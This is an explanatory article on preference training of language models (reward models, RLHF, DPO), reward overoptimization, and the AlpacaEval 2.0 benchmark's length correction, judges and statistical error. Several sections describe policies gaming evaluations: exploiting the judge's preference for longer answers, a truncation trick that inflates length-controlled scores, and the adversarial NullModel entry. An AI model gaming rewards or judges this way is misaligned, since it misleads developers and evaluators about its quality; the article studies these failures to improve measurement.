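# How reward models and aligned language models perform on unfamiliar prompts, and what AlpacaEval 2.0 and similar benchmarks show

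## Reward models, aligned policies and judged win rates

Preference alignment trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. It comes after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and, usually, to imitate good example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect comparisons, each with a prompt, two candidate answers, and a label showing which is better. People supply the labels, or another language model does so at lower cost. Training on these comparisons changes how the model answers every prompt, including prompts quite unlike those in the comparisons.

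Researchers often check the results of alignment training with automatic tests. In the widely used AlpacaEval 2.0, a language model compares the new model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. How the training works affects both whether alignment carries over to unfamiliar prompts and whether a score of this kind would reveal a failure.

The classic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI used it to train models to summarize Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the original human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate examples. In this literature, the model that writes the answers is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning.

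### From a preference pair to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes its running example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. In the example, a user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. An older model, Flan-T5-XXL, answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change, so the user should check a recent source. The annotator prefers GPT-4's answer. A *preference pair* is a prompt with two answers, one marked as preferred.

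The preference label records only which answer won, not why. GPT-4's answer is correct, but it is also longer and more cautious, so a model fitted to many such pairs could learn to favor any of these traits.

A *reward model* turns pairs like this into scores. It is usually a language model whose final layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$. The link between scores and preferences is the *Bradley–Terry model*, a statistical rule from 1952. Under this rule the chance that people prefer answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ depends only on the difference between the two scores:

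$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 2.0 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and $\sigma(1.5)$ is about 0.82, so the model puts the chance of the annotator's choice at 82%. Training minimizes the average, over all pairs, of the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

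The loss for this pair is 0.20. If the model had swapped the two scores, the loss would be 1.70, and training would raise the preferred response's score relative to the other's.

Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same probability and loss, so a reward has no absolute meaning. Preference pairs constrain how answers to one prompt rank against each other, but they don't determine whether a 2.0 on one prompt is as good as a 2.0 on another.

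### Training the policy on the scores

The policy now writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more probable. No person looks at the new answers. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the *reference model*, usually the policy after supervised fine-tuning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The penalty for a single answer is $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the policy is 100 times more likely than the reference model to write the Ramaphosa answer, the penalty is 0.46, and the net reward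 falls from 2.0 to 1.54.

Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing into a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are known to be reliable.

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution:

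$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big) + \beta \log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ is hopeless to compute, since it sums over every possible answer, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model subtracts one answer's reward from another's for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ drops out. What remains of the reward is $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, which researchers call the *implicit reward*. Put in place of the score in the Bradley–Terry loss, it gives a loss on the policy itself:

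$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)$$

To reproduce the 82% from the example with $\beta$ at 0.1, the policy has to shift the odds between the two answers by a factor of $e^{15}$, about 3.3 million. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), so a 50-token answer becomes 3.3 million times more likely if each token becomes only about 35% more likely.

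DPO removes the separate reward model, but it still has to generalize from a finite set of preference pairs. Its derivation assumes that the answers in those pairs were sampled from the reference model, whereas practitioners prefer to reuse public datasets in which other models wrote the answers. Rafailov and colleagues reduce this mismatch by first fine-tuning the reference model on the preferred answers.

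### Prompt shift and response shift

*Prompt shift* occurs when the test prompts come from a different source than the training prompts. For example, a reward model trained on people's comparisons of answers to cooking questions might have to score advice on a dispute with a landlord. *Response shift* occurs when the answers come from different models than those in the training data. The questions might still be about cooking, but a newer model answers them with headings and a table of substitutions that no model in the training data produced. Data from the same source as the training data is *in-distribution*, and data from a different source is *out-of-distribution*.

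A new prompt does not always involve a distribution shift. If the training data includes cooking questions, for example, a held-out cooking question is new but similar. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes cases where the reward model has not seen the prompts, the models that wrote the answers, or both. Its unseen prompts come from the same dataset as the training prompts, so they are a milder test than the landlord example.

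The two shifts can compound. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a ceiling on how far the average learned reward can stray from the true one:

$$\text{error in use} \;\le\; C_{\text{prompt}} \times C_{\text{policy}} \times \text{typical error on the training data}$$

Each factor is 1 when the test data matches the training data, and grows as the test data concentrates on cases that were rare in training. If coding questions make up 10% of a reward model's training prompts but half of the prompts it is used on, $C_{\text{prompt}}$ is about 1.67. If the change in answers contributes a factor of 3, the error is at most five times the training error.

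The formula gives an upper bound on the error, and the actual error may be far smaller. It also fails in the case people most want to know about. If the training data contained no landlord disputes, the ratio behind $C_{\text{prompt}}$ has a zero in its denominator, so there is no finite bound.

### Why training itself shifts the answers

Response shift occurs even without a new model, because preference training changes what the policy writes. In the standard recipe, the reward model learns from answers that the policy wrote before this training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, states that the harder the policy is optimized, the more it may produce answers unlike the labelled ones.

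Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the reward model that best fits the starting policy's answers is generally not the one that best fits a later policy's answers. More labels on the old answers would not fix this, even in unlimited numbers, because no reward model in practice matches human preferences everywhere. Instead, they periodically retrain the reward model on the original pairs, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy would be more likely to write. This improved the final policies on a summarization task and a chatbot task without new labels, which is fairly good evidence that the shift in the policy's answers had been making the results worse.

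Optimization makes the policy drift toward answers that score high, and an answer can score high because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Small errors that average out across the training pairs can therefore become large errors in the answers the policy writes.

*Overoptimization* is the result: the learned reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it without paying for human labels at every step. They let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for true human preference, a *gold reward model*, and used it to label 100,000 pairs. On these labels they trained smaller reward models and optimized policies against them. The small models' scores climbed, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting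 policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ governs the early gains and $b$ the later decline. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$.

Random noise in the scores does not easily explain the decline. If the learned score were the gold score plus independent noise, then under fairly standard assumptions a higher learned score would still mean a better answer on average, though by less than the score suggested. The curve would rise less than expected but would not turn down. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the downturn mainly to answers falling outside the reward model's training distribution, where features that used to go with quality no longer do. They also found that the KL penalty in their setup did not improve the trade-off between gold score and distance, and acted much like stopping early. This fits poorly with the usual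 account, but they warn that it may depend on their training settings.

The amount of preference data only weakly affects how far a policy can safely move. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the gain in true reward that grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL divergence. The formula closely fitted their experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter gold model. Taken at face value, it implies that increasing the number of comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 raises the attainable gain by about a quarter. Their theory summarizes the differences between prompts in a single number, so it is much more relevant to response shift than to prompt shift.

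Overoptimization also affects DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold reward and found that the formula Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning described DPO-type methods too, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

Still, overoptimization does not occur in every run. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a reward based on a judge model's calibrated probabilities stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy through all 100 training steps. That run was short, and its questions had an answer key, which most conversations lack.

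### From verdicts to a win rate

The lack of an answer key also makes testing hard. A program can check a sum or run a piece of code, and developers now train models directly on such checks, but no such check exists for an email to a landlord. Older automatic metrics measure how much an answer overlaps with a reference text, but two excellent emails may share few words. Human readers can compare them, but this is slow and costs money.

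In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) studied a cheaper substitute for human judges. An *LLM judge* is a large language model (LLM) that reads a prompt and two answers, then picks the better answer or declares a tie. It can also grade a single answer. Because the order of the answers can sway the verdict, they ask the judge twice, swapping the order, and count a win only if it picks the same answer both times. GPT-4's verdicts matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

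That figure is only partly reassuring, because it doesn't show whether the remaining disagreements are random or favor a particular style. Random disagreements mostly pull every model's score toward the middle without changing the ranking. Disagreements that favor a style consistently raise the scores of models that use it, and a larger test set does not correct this.

A *win rate* averages the verdicts. In the definition of Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, the judge gives a probability $f$ that the answer of the model under test, $z_m$, beats the answer of a fixed baseline model, $z_b$, and

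$$\text{win rate} = 100 \times \mathbb{E}_x\big[f(z_m, z_b, x)\big]$$

If a judge gives a model probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 of beating the baseline on three prompts, the model's win rate is the average, 60%. A baseline tested against itself scores 50%, so a model with a 30% win rate is losing to the baseline, though it may be much better than the model it replaced. The average doesn't show how wins are spread across prompts, since a model can score 60% by being slightly better on every prompt or by winning outright on six in ten and failing badly on the other four.

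### Where a reported gain can mislead

When a team reports that its new training method raises a model's win rate from 20% to 30%, the reward model used in training may still be flawed. Its accuracy on held-out pairs measures how well it judges answers like those it learned from. Liu and colleagues stress that this accuracy does not guarantee good results once a policy has trained against the reward model. If the reward model overrates some habit, the policy learns that habit. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, therefore advises researchers to test the policy independently of the reward model that trained it.

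A sound reward model does not guarantee that the policy will behave well on new prompts. In the standard recipe, the reward model scores responses only during training. When a user later asks about a landlord, for example, the policy relies on the behaviour it learned from the training prompts. A win rate on a fixed set of prompts can reveal bad behaviour only if those prompts differ from the training prompts in the same ways as the user's prompts.

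The judge is also a trained model with biases, and a policy can raise its win rate by shifting its responses toward them. The risk is greatest when a language model also supplied the training preferences, as in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset. A bias shared by the labelling model and the judge raises both the learned reward and the win rate, so the win rate wrongly appears to be independent confirmation of the reward.

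## AlpacaEval 2.0 and its correction for answer length

AlpacaEval 2.0 gives a model 805 fixed prompts and compares each answer with GPT-4 Turbo's answer to the same prompt. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's leading model in late 2023, is also the judge. It receives the prompt and the two answers in random order and picks the better one with a single token. The software records the probability of that choice, so a narrow preference might count as 0.55 of a win. Zheng and colleagues ran their judge twice, once in each order, whereas AlpacaEval runs its judge once and relies on the random order to turn any preference for the first answer into noise.

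According to AlpacaEval's documentation, a run costs less than $10 and takes less than three minutes. For *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) paid crowdworkers $242 to judge one model on nearly the same prompts. At the lower price, a team can score every variant of a training method while developing it.

The first version, from 2023, used a much weaker baseline, OpenAI's text-davinci-003. GPT-4 beat it 95% of the time, which left little room for better models to score higher. The maintainers changed the baseline to GPT-4 Turbo in January 2024. In March 2024 they made the *length-controlled (LC) win rate* the default score, which estimates what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length.

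### Where the prompts come from

AlpacaEval's prompts come from five existing test sets: 252 from Self-Instruct, 188 from Open Assistant, 156 from Koala, 129 from Anthropic's helpfulness data and 80 from Vicuna. The *AlpacaFarm* team had wanted to test models on requests that people typed into the web demo of Alpaca, an early Stanford chatbot, but could not release those requests for privacy reasons, so they combined these public sets instead. The prompts include a question about the causes of the Great Depression, a request for toys that encourage imaginative play, and a request for a Martin Luther King speech as a rap song. Most are short, and EvalScope's *alpaca eval*, a page in the documentation of an evaluation toolkit, gives a mean of 165 characters.

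To check whether the benchmark's prompts could stand in for real ones, the team picked 200 real demo requests by hand, leaving out unsafe questions, personal details and questions about the chatbot itself. They then scored 11 systems on both sets, and the win rates agreed closely ($r^2 = 0.97$). This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most sensible collections of prompts would separate systems across a range this wide, from a raw language model that won 11% of its comparisons to GPT-4, which won 79%. The team also acknowledges that the demo requests were simple and had no follow-up turns.

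The amount of prompt shift in AlpacaEval 2.0 depends on the policy's training data, which for many published methods is UltraFeedback. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) draws its 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. About 20,000 came from ShareGPT, which collects people's conversations with ChatGPT, and 10,000 each from two instruction datasets, UltraChat and Evol-Instruct. About 21,000 more came from FLAN, a collection of standard language-processing tasks, and the rest from two sets of questions that test truthfulness. None of the six is among AlpacaEval's five sources.

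Cui and colleagues also searched their data for 13-word sequences that appeared in AlpacaEval or two other test sets, and removed the 48 examples they found. Such a search misses paraphrased prompts and any prompt shorter than 13 words, such as "Discuss the causes of the Great Depression".

Moving from UltraFeedback to AlpacaEval is therefore a mild prompt shift, since around 60% of UltraFeedback's prompts are general requests to a chatbot, and so are AlpacaEval's. A good score is evidence that alignment carries over from one collection of everyday requests to another, but it is little evidence of how a model handles long documents, extended conversations, languages other than English or harmful requests.

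An experiment in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) gives some idea of how much the training prompts matter by training the same starting model on UltraFeedback's sources one at a time. About 20,000 chat-style prompts from ShareGPT raised the model's instruction-following score from 44.2 to 50.3. A similar number of FLAN prompts, which are unlike a user's requests, raised it to 48.9, so most of the gain did not depend on chat-style prompts. The ShareGPT prompts also lowered the model's safety score from 91.8 to 87.5, a drop AlpacaEval would have missed because it does not measure safety.

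The maintainers warn that their simple prompts probably make open models look closer to the best commercial ones than they are. A later result in *RainbowPO* supports this warning. Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on UltraFeedback prompts, and it reached an LC win rate of 51.7%. The small model therefore beat GPT-4 Turbo by this measure, but that does not mean it was more capable.

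### How the correction works

LLM judges tend to prefer longer answers. When two answers differed by more than 30 characters, the GPT-4 judge in the first AlpacaEval chose the longer one 68% of the time. Because crowdworkers did so almost as often, 64% of the time, the designers at first did not correct for length. Once the test had a public leaderboard, they found that models could exploit the judge's preference in ways that would probably not have worked on people.

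In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois and colleagues correct for this with a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. For each prompt $x$, it predicts the probability that the judge prefers the tested model $m$ to the baseline $b$:

$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} \;+\; \underbrace{\phi_{m,b} \tanh\big(\Delta_x / s\big)}_{\text{length}} \;+\; \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

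This is the Bradley–Terry model with extra terms. The model term is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline. In the length term, $\Delta_x$ is the length of the tested model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how strongly the verdicts depend on length. Because $\tanh$ flattens out, extra length has less effect as the difference grows. In the instruction term, $\gamma_x$ is the prompt's difficulty for the baseline, and the $\psi$ coefficients let its effect vary between models.

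To get the LC win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length difference to zero, which removes the middle term, and average what remains over the prompts:

$$\text{LC win rate} = 100 \times \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)\Big]$$

Suppose a hypothetical model has a model effect of −0.2, a length coefficient of 1 and no instruction term, and its answers are all one standard deviation longer than those of the baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. Since $\tanh(1)$ is 0.76, the sum is 0.56 and the predicted win rate is $\sigma(0.56)$, about 64%. Without the length term, the sum is −0.2 and the LC win rate is 45%, so the model loses to the baseline. If its answers were two standard deviations longer, its raw win rate would be 68%, but its LC win rate would still be 45%.

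A real fit could not work with lengths as uniform as these. If every answer were longer than the baseline's by the same amount, the length term would be constant, and the regression could not separate it from the model term. The length gap has to vary between prompts so that the regression can compare verdicts where the model wrote much more than the baseline with verdicts where it wrote about the same or less.

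Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulty terms $\gamma_x$ with a joint fit to all the models on the leaderboard, which then numbered more than 120. They then keep these terms fixed and fit the other coefficients separately for each model, so adding a new model does not change the old scores. The formula also keeps win rates symmetric, so if one model scores 60% against another, the second scores 40% against the first.

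A model's developer could try to exploit the correction by cutting every weak answer down to a few characters and leaving the strong ones whole. The losing answers would then be short, so the regression would attribute the losses to length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this on GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% but the LC win rate was 25.9%. They therefore added a mild penalty on large length coefficients, which lowered the LC win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw score.

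### What the correction changed

Dubois and colleagues asked several models to answer the 805 prompts three times: normally, as concisely as possible, and with as much detail as possible. These are the resulting win rates, in percent:

| Model | Concise, raw | Concise, LC | Standard, raw | Standard, LC | Detailed, raw | Detailed, LC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
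| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 22.0 |

GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate varied by 41 points depending on whether a sentence added to the prompt asked for concise or detailed answers. Its length-controlled (LC) win rate varied by only 10 points, and Mixtral's hardly varied at all. The correction did less for the other models. Claude 2.1's range shrank only from 15 points to 12, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's grew from 5.4 to 6.2. The paper's summary measure, a normalized standard deviation across the three prompt versions, still fell from 26% to 10%. It fell partly because the corrected scores are higher, which makes a swing of the same size smaller in relative terms. For example, Claude 2.1's detailed answers scored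 2.7 times as high as its concise ones before the correction and 1.7 times as high after it.

The leaderboard changed a good deal. GPT-4 Turbo's own answers averaged 2,049 characters, and models that wrote much less than that gained the most:

| Model | Average length (characters) | Raw win rate | LC win rate | Places gained or lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% | +20 |
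| Mistral Large | 1,362 | 21.4% | 32.7% | +10 |
| Claude 2 | 1,069 | 17.2% | 28.2% | +9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% | +5 |
| Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO (best of 16) | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% | −8 |
| Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM | 2,521 | 33.2% | 29.7% | −8 |
| Guanaco 13B | 1,774 | 3.5% | 3.0% | −12 |

Guanaco is an odd case because, near the bottom of the table, losing half a point can lower a model's rank by many places. The two Mistral-based models matter more here. Both are open models that had preference training with the reward model PairRM, and both ranked above Claude 3 Opus before the correction. Dubois and colleagues consider the pattern consistent with open models having exploited the judge's preference for longer answers. One would also expect this pattern if PairRM and the judge shared that preference.

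The paper's other main result is that correcting for length brought AlpacaEval 2.0's rankings closer to those of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Across the 38 models on both leaderboards, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, which corresponds to a drop in the typical error from about 3.8 ranks to about 2.2.

The evidence for this improvement is moderately strong. Dubois and colleagues tested it with a bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on many random resamples of the data, and got a p-value of 0.07, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. They also compared several possible corrections by their correlation with Arena, so the 0.98 for the best one is probably slightly too high. Arena voters have biases too. The most important limitation is that the 38 models differ enormously in quality, so a benchmark can put them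 in nearly the right order and still be wrong about a two-point gap between two versions of one model, which is the comparison a paper on a new training method usually needs.

### When a longer answer is a better answer

The LC win rate treats length as a bias to remove, but preference training can lengthen answers by improving them. In an example from *AlpacaFarm*, a model was asked for the five most common causes of stress. Before preference training, it named five in a single sentence. Afterwards, it gave a numbered list that explained how each one causes stress. Across the test prompts, generating 16 answers and keeping the one the reward model scored highest raised the average length from 278 to 570 characters. Some of the extra text was surely padding, but users presumably wanted some of it.

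The regression cannot separate these, because its data consist only of verdicts, lengths and the identities of models and prompts. Suppose that half of the length effect in the invented example came from useful content. A fair correction would then remove only the other half, giving a sum of −0.2 + 0.38 = 0.18 and a win rate of about 55%. The win rate is 64% with no correction and 45% with a full one, and the data are not enough to determine which of the three figures is right.

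The AlpacaEval maintainers tested a rule that always picks the longer answer, and it matched the majority of their crowdworkers 62.2% of the time. A single crowdworker matched the majority of the others 65.7% of the time, and the GPT-4 judge did so 69.2% of the time. Random picks would match 50% of the time, so the length rule achieves most of a single crowdworker's improvement over chance. These human judgments don't show whether people value what longer answers contain or hurried crowdworkers use length as a shortcut. The maintainers suspect the second, because they noticed that their crowdworkers often favored style over factual accuracy.

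The best argument for the correction is that it moved the ranking closer to the votes of Arena's users. If extra length were mostly extra quality, removing its effect should have moved the ranking away from those votes. This supports the correction on average across many models, but doesn't show that it is right for any particular model. A model that writes more because it covers more will lose points it deserved.

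In the first table, GPT-4 Turbo's corrected win rate still fell from 50% to 41.9% when the model was asked to be brief. It is hard to tell whether the regression missed some of the length bias or the brief answers left out things that mattered, in which case the score should have fallen.

### Other ways to handle length

Dubois and colleagues compared their method with two that other developers had proposed. The *length-balanced* win rate averages a model's win rate on prompts where it wrote more than the baseline and its win rate on prompts where it wrote less. For example, a model that won 70% of the 700 prompts where it wrote more and 30% of the 105 where it wrote less would have a raw win rate of 65% but a length-balanced one of 50%. The 105 prompts count for as much as the 700, which makes the score noisy and easy to manipulate. The truncation trick raised the length-balanced win rate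 by 40.8 points.

The *length-normalized* win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average difference in length. It did surprisingly well. Its correlation with Arena was 0.96, and truncating answers raised it by 3.6 points, compared with 8.5 for the LC win rate. However, it no longer behaves like a win rate, because two models' scores against each other need not add up to 100%.

Evaluators can also match answer lengths before judging. *AlpacaFarm* prompted ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters, which made them comparable in length to the other models' answers. Crowdworkers then preferred ChatGPT to the baseline 52.9% of the time, and preferred the paper's own 7-billion-parameter model, after reinforcement learning, 55.1% of the time. With a slightly different automatic judge and no length limit, ChatGPT won 89% of its comparisons and the smaller model won 44%. The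 length limit had put ChatGPT at a disadvantage.

Comparing a model with the version from before preference training may be more informative about the training method than comparing it with GPT-4. In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 propose new loss functions to replace DPO's, and tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2.0 against both baselines. Their DPO model beat the version from before preference training 78.7% of the time, but its length-controlled (LC) win rate was 63.3%. By this estimate, length accounted for more than half of its lead over 50%.

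Against GPT-4, the correction had the opposite effect, raising the DPO policy's win rate from 11.2% to 12.8%. A policy's answers can be longer than they were before training but still shorter than GPT-4's, so whether the correction raises or lowers its score depends on the opponent. If a paper reports only the comparison with GPT-4, readers may not see how much the training lengthened the answers.

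Length is only one weakness of the judge. Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, a software vendor's glossary page, lists 86.5% as the highest LC win rate ever entered. That score belongs to NullModel, an adversarial entry designed to show that the benchmark can be gamed. No adjustment for length would have stopped it. Ordinary policies are not attacks of this kind, but NullModel shows that an entry can get a very high LC win rate without being a useful model.

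### How far a score can move by chance

With 805 prompts, luck in which prompts are on the list matters too. If every verdict were a clear win or loss, the standard error of a win rate $p$ would be

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{805}}$$

or about 1.8 percentage points at a win rate of 50% and 1.0 at 9%. Doubling the standard error gives a rough 95% margin, so a model at 50% could easily have scored 47% or 53% on another 805 prompts of the same kind.

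Reported standard errors are a little smaller than the formula gives, because the judge outputs probabilities, and values like 0.6 and 0.4 vary less than ones and zeros. Zhao and colleagues report 1.46 points for a raw win rate of 42.3%, where the formula gives 1.74. Lu and colleagues report 0.97 points for 11.2%, where the formula gives 1.11.

The errors reported for the LC win rate are much smaller, between 0.70 and 0.80 for the policies of Zhao and colleagues with LC win rates of 42% to 52%. Some reduction is justified, because much of the variation between verdicts comes from some prompts being harder than others for any model compared with GPT-4 Turbo, and the regression estimates this difficulty from the whole leaderboard. But the figures are probably too low. Lu and colleagues report an LC error of 0.30 for the DPO policy against its earlier self, where the raw error is 1.26. Such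 a small error suggests that it was calculated only from how much the fitted probabilities vary between prompts. If neither length nor difficulty had any effect, every prompt would get the same fitted probability and this method would give an error of zero, although the model's true win rate would be as uncertain as before. A full calculation would include the uncertainty in the coefficients, which is greatest for models that almost always write more than the baseline.

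The formula ignores the fact that both policies in a comparison answer the same prompts. A hard prompt tends to lower both scores, so part of the random error cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. RainbowPO, which combines parts of several DPO variants, had a raw win rate of 47.9%, compared with 43.9% for DPO, each with a standard error of about 1.5 points. If the errors were independent, the standard error of the gap would be 2.1 points, and the 4-point gap would be borderline. If the verdicts on the two policies had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would be 1.5 points, and the gap would be fairly convincing. Researchers can calculate the standard error of the gap from the verdicts on individual prompts, but not from a table of win rates and standard errors alone.

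The AlpacaEval maintainers used such paired tests on the first version of the benchmark and found that 150 prompts were enough to separate 74 of 78 pairs of models. But those models' win rates ranged widely, from 15% to 95% on the maintainers' short leaderboard. They also found that the Self-Instruct prompts, the largest of the five groups, were the least useful for telling models apart.

None of these errors accounts for variation between training runs. Lu and colleagues trained a DPO policy with a public recipe and also tested the official model trained with the same recipe. Their policy had an LC win rate of 12.8%, and the official model had 14.7%. DiscoPOP, the best-known of their new loss functions, scored 14.8%, so its lead over their own DPO run was about as large as the gap between the two DPO runs. Lu and colleagues say that the differences among their top methods are mostly not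 significant.

Zhao and colleagues used AlpacaEval scores to choose some of their training settings and then reported results on the same 805 prompts, which adds another bias. If a team tries ten equally good settings, and each score has an independent error of 1.5 points, the best score will be about 2 points above the average. Choosing settings on a separate set of prompts would avoid this.

### After the judge's retirement

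The default judge is gpt-4-1106-preview, a snapshot of GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gave two shutdown dates for it, March 26 and October 23, 2026. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that the model was already unavailable after the March date. Both dates have now passed, and OpenAI states that models it has shut down no longer accept requests through the standard interface. Some customers may be able to arrange dedicated access, but most researchers can no longer run the default version of AlpacaEval 2.0.

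The maintainers stored GPT-4 Turbo's answers to the 805 prompts, along with many other models' answers and the judge's verdicts on them. Anyone can still recalculate an old LC win rate. They can also compare a new model's answers with the original baseline's, but they need another judge to decide which answers are better.

Changing the judge changes the scale of the win rates. When Zhao and colleagues scored one DPO policy with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, its LC win rate was 41.9%. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the same answers got 57.8%. This 16-point difference is larger than the improvement most new training methods report. The order of the models can change as well. Win rates from a new judge are therefore not comparable with those from an old one. A sound comparison requires having the new judge score the older models' stored answers too, and refitting the regression, because the difficulty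 terms $\gamma_x$ also come from the old judge's verdicts.

Switching to another commercial judge model would only postpone the problem. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the natural replacements, on January 14, 2027. Researchers can keep using a judge with downloadable weights, such as Llama 3 70B, for as long as they like.

In July 2026, EvalScope still offered AlpacaEval with gpt-4-1106-preview as the default judge, although that model had been retired, and it did not include the length-controlled (LC) win rate. The test's availability does not show that new research relies on it. When a new paper does report an AlpacaEval 2.0 score, the score is hard to interpret without knowing which model was the judge.

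## How the choice of judge changes the verdict

When Llama 3 70B replaced GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, one DPO policy's length-controlled win rate rose by 16 points, though its answers were the same. Such a shift matters little if every model's score changes by the same amount, because the ranking stays the same, but it can distort the ranking if the judge favors particular models, especially those that learned from it.

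Judges differ in strictness. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models mark 600 question-and-answer pairs as correct or incorrect. Swapping one judge for another changed leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points but rarely changed accuracy much.

### The order of the answers

Many judges favor the answer they read first, or the one they read second, regardless of what it contains. To measure this *position bias*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, showed 21 judges the same pairs of answers in both orders. Each answer comes first half the time, so a judge that ignores position should pick the first answer in half of its verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within 0.2 percentage points of that, while Qwen 3 8B, a small model, was 19.2 points away. Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-5.4 was off by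 8.3 points and the much older GPT-4o by 4.5, though Norman and colleagues had switched off GPT-5.4's step-by-step reasoning to keep the judges comparable.

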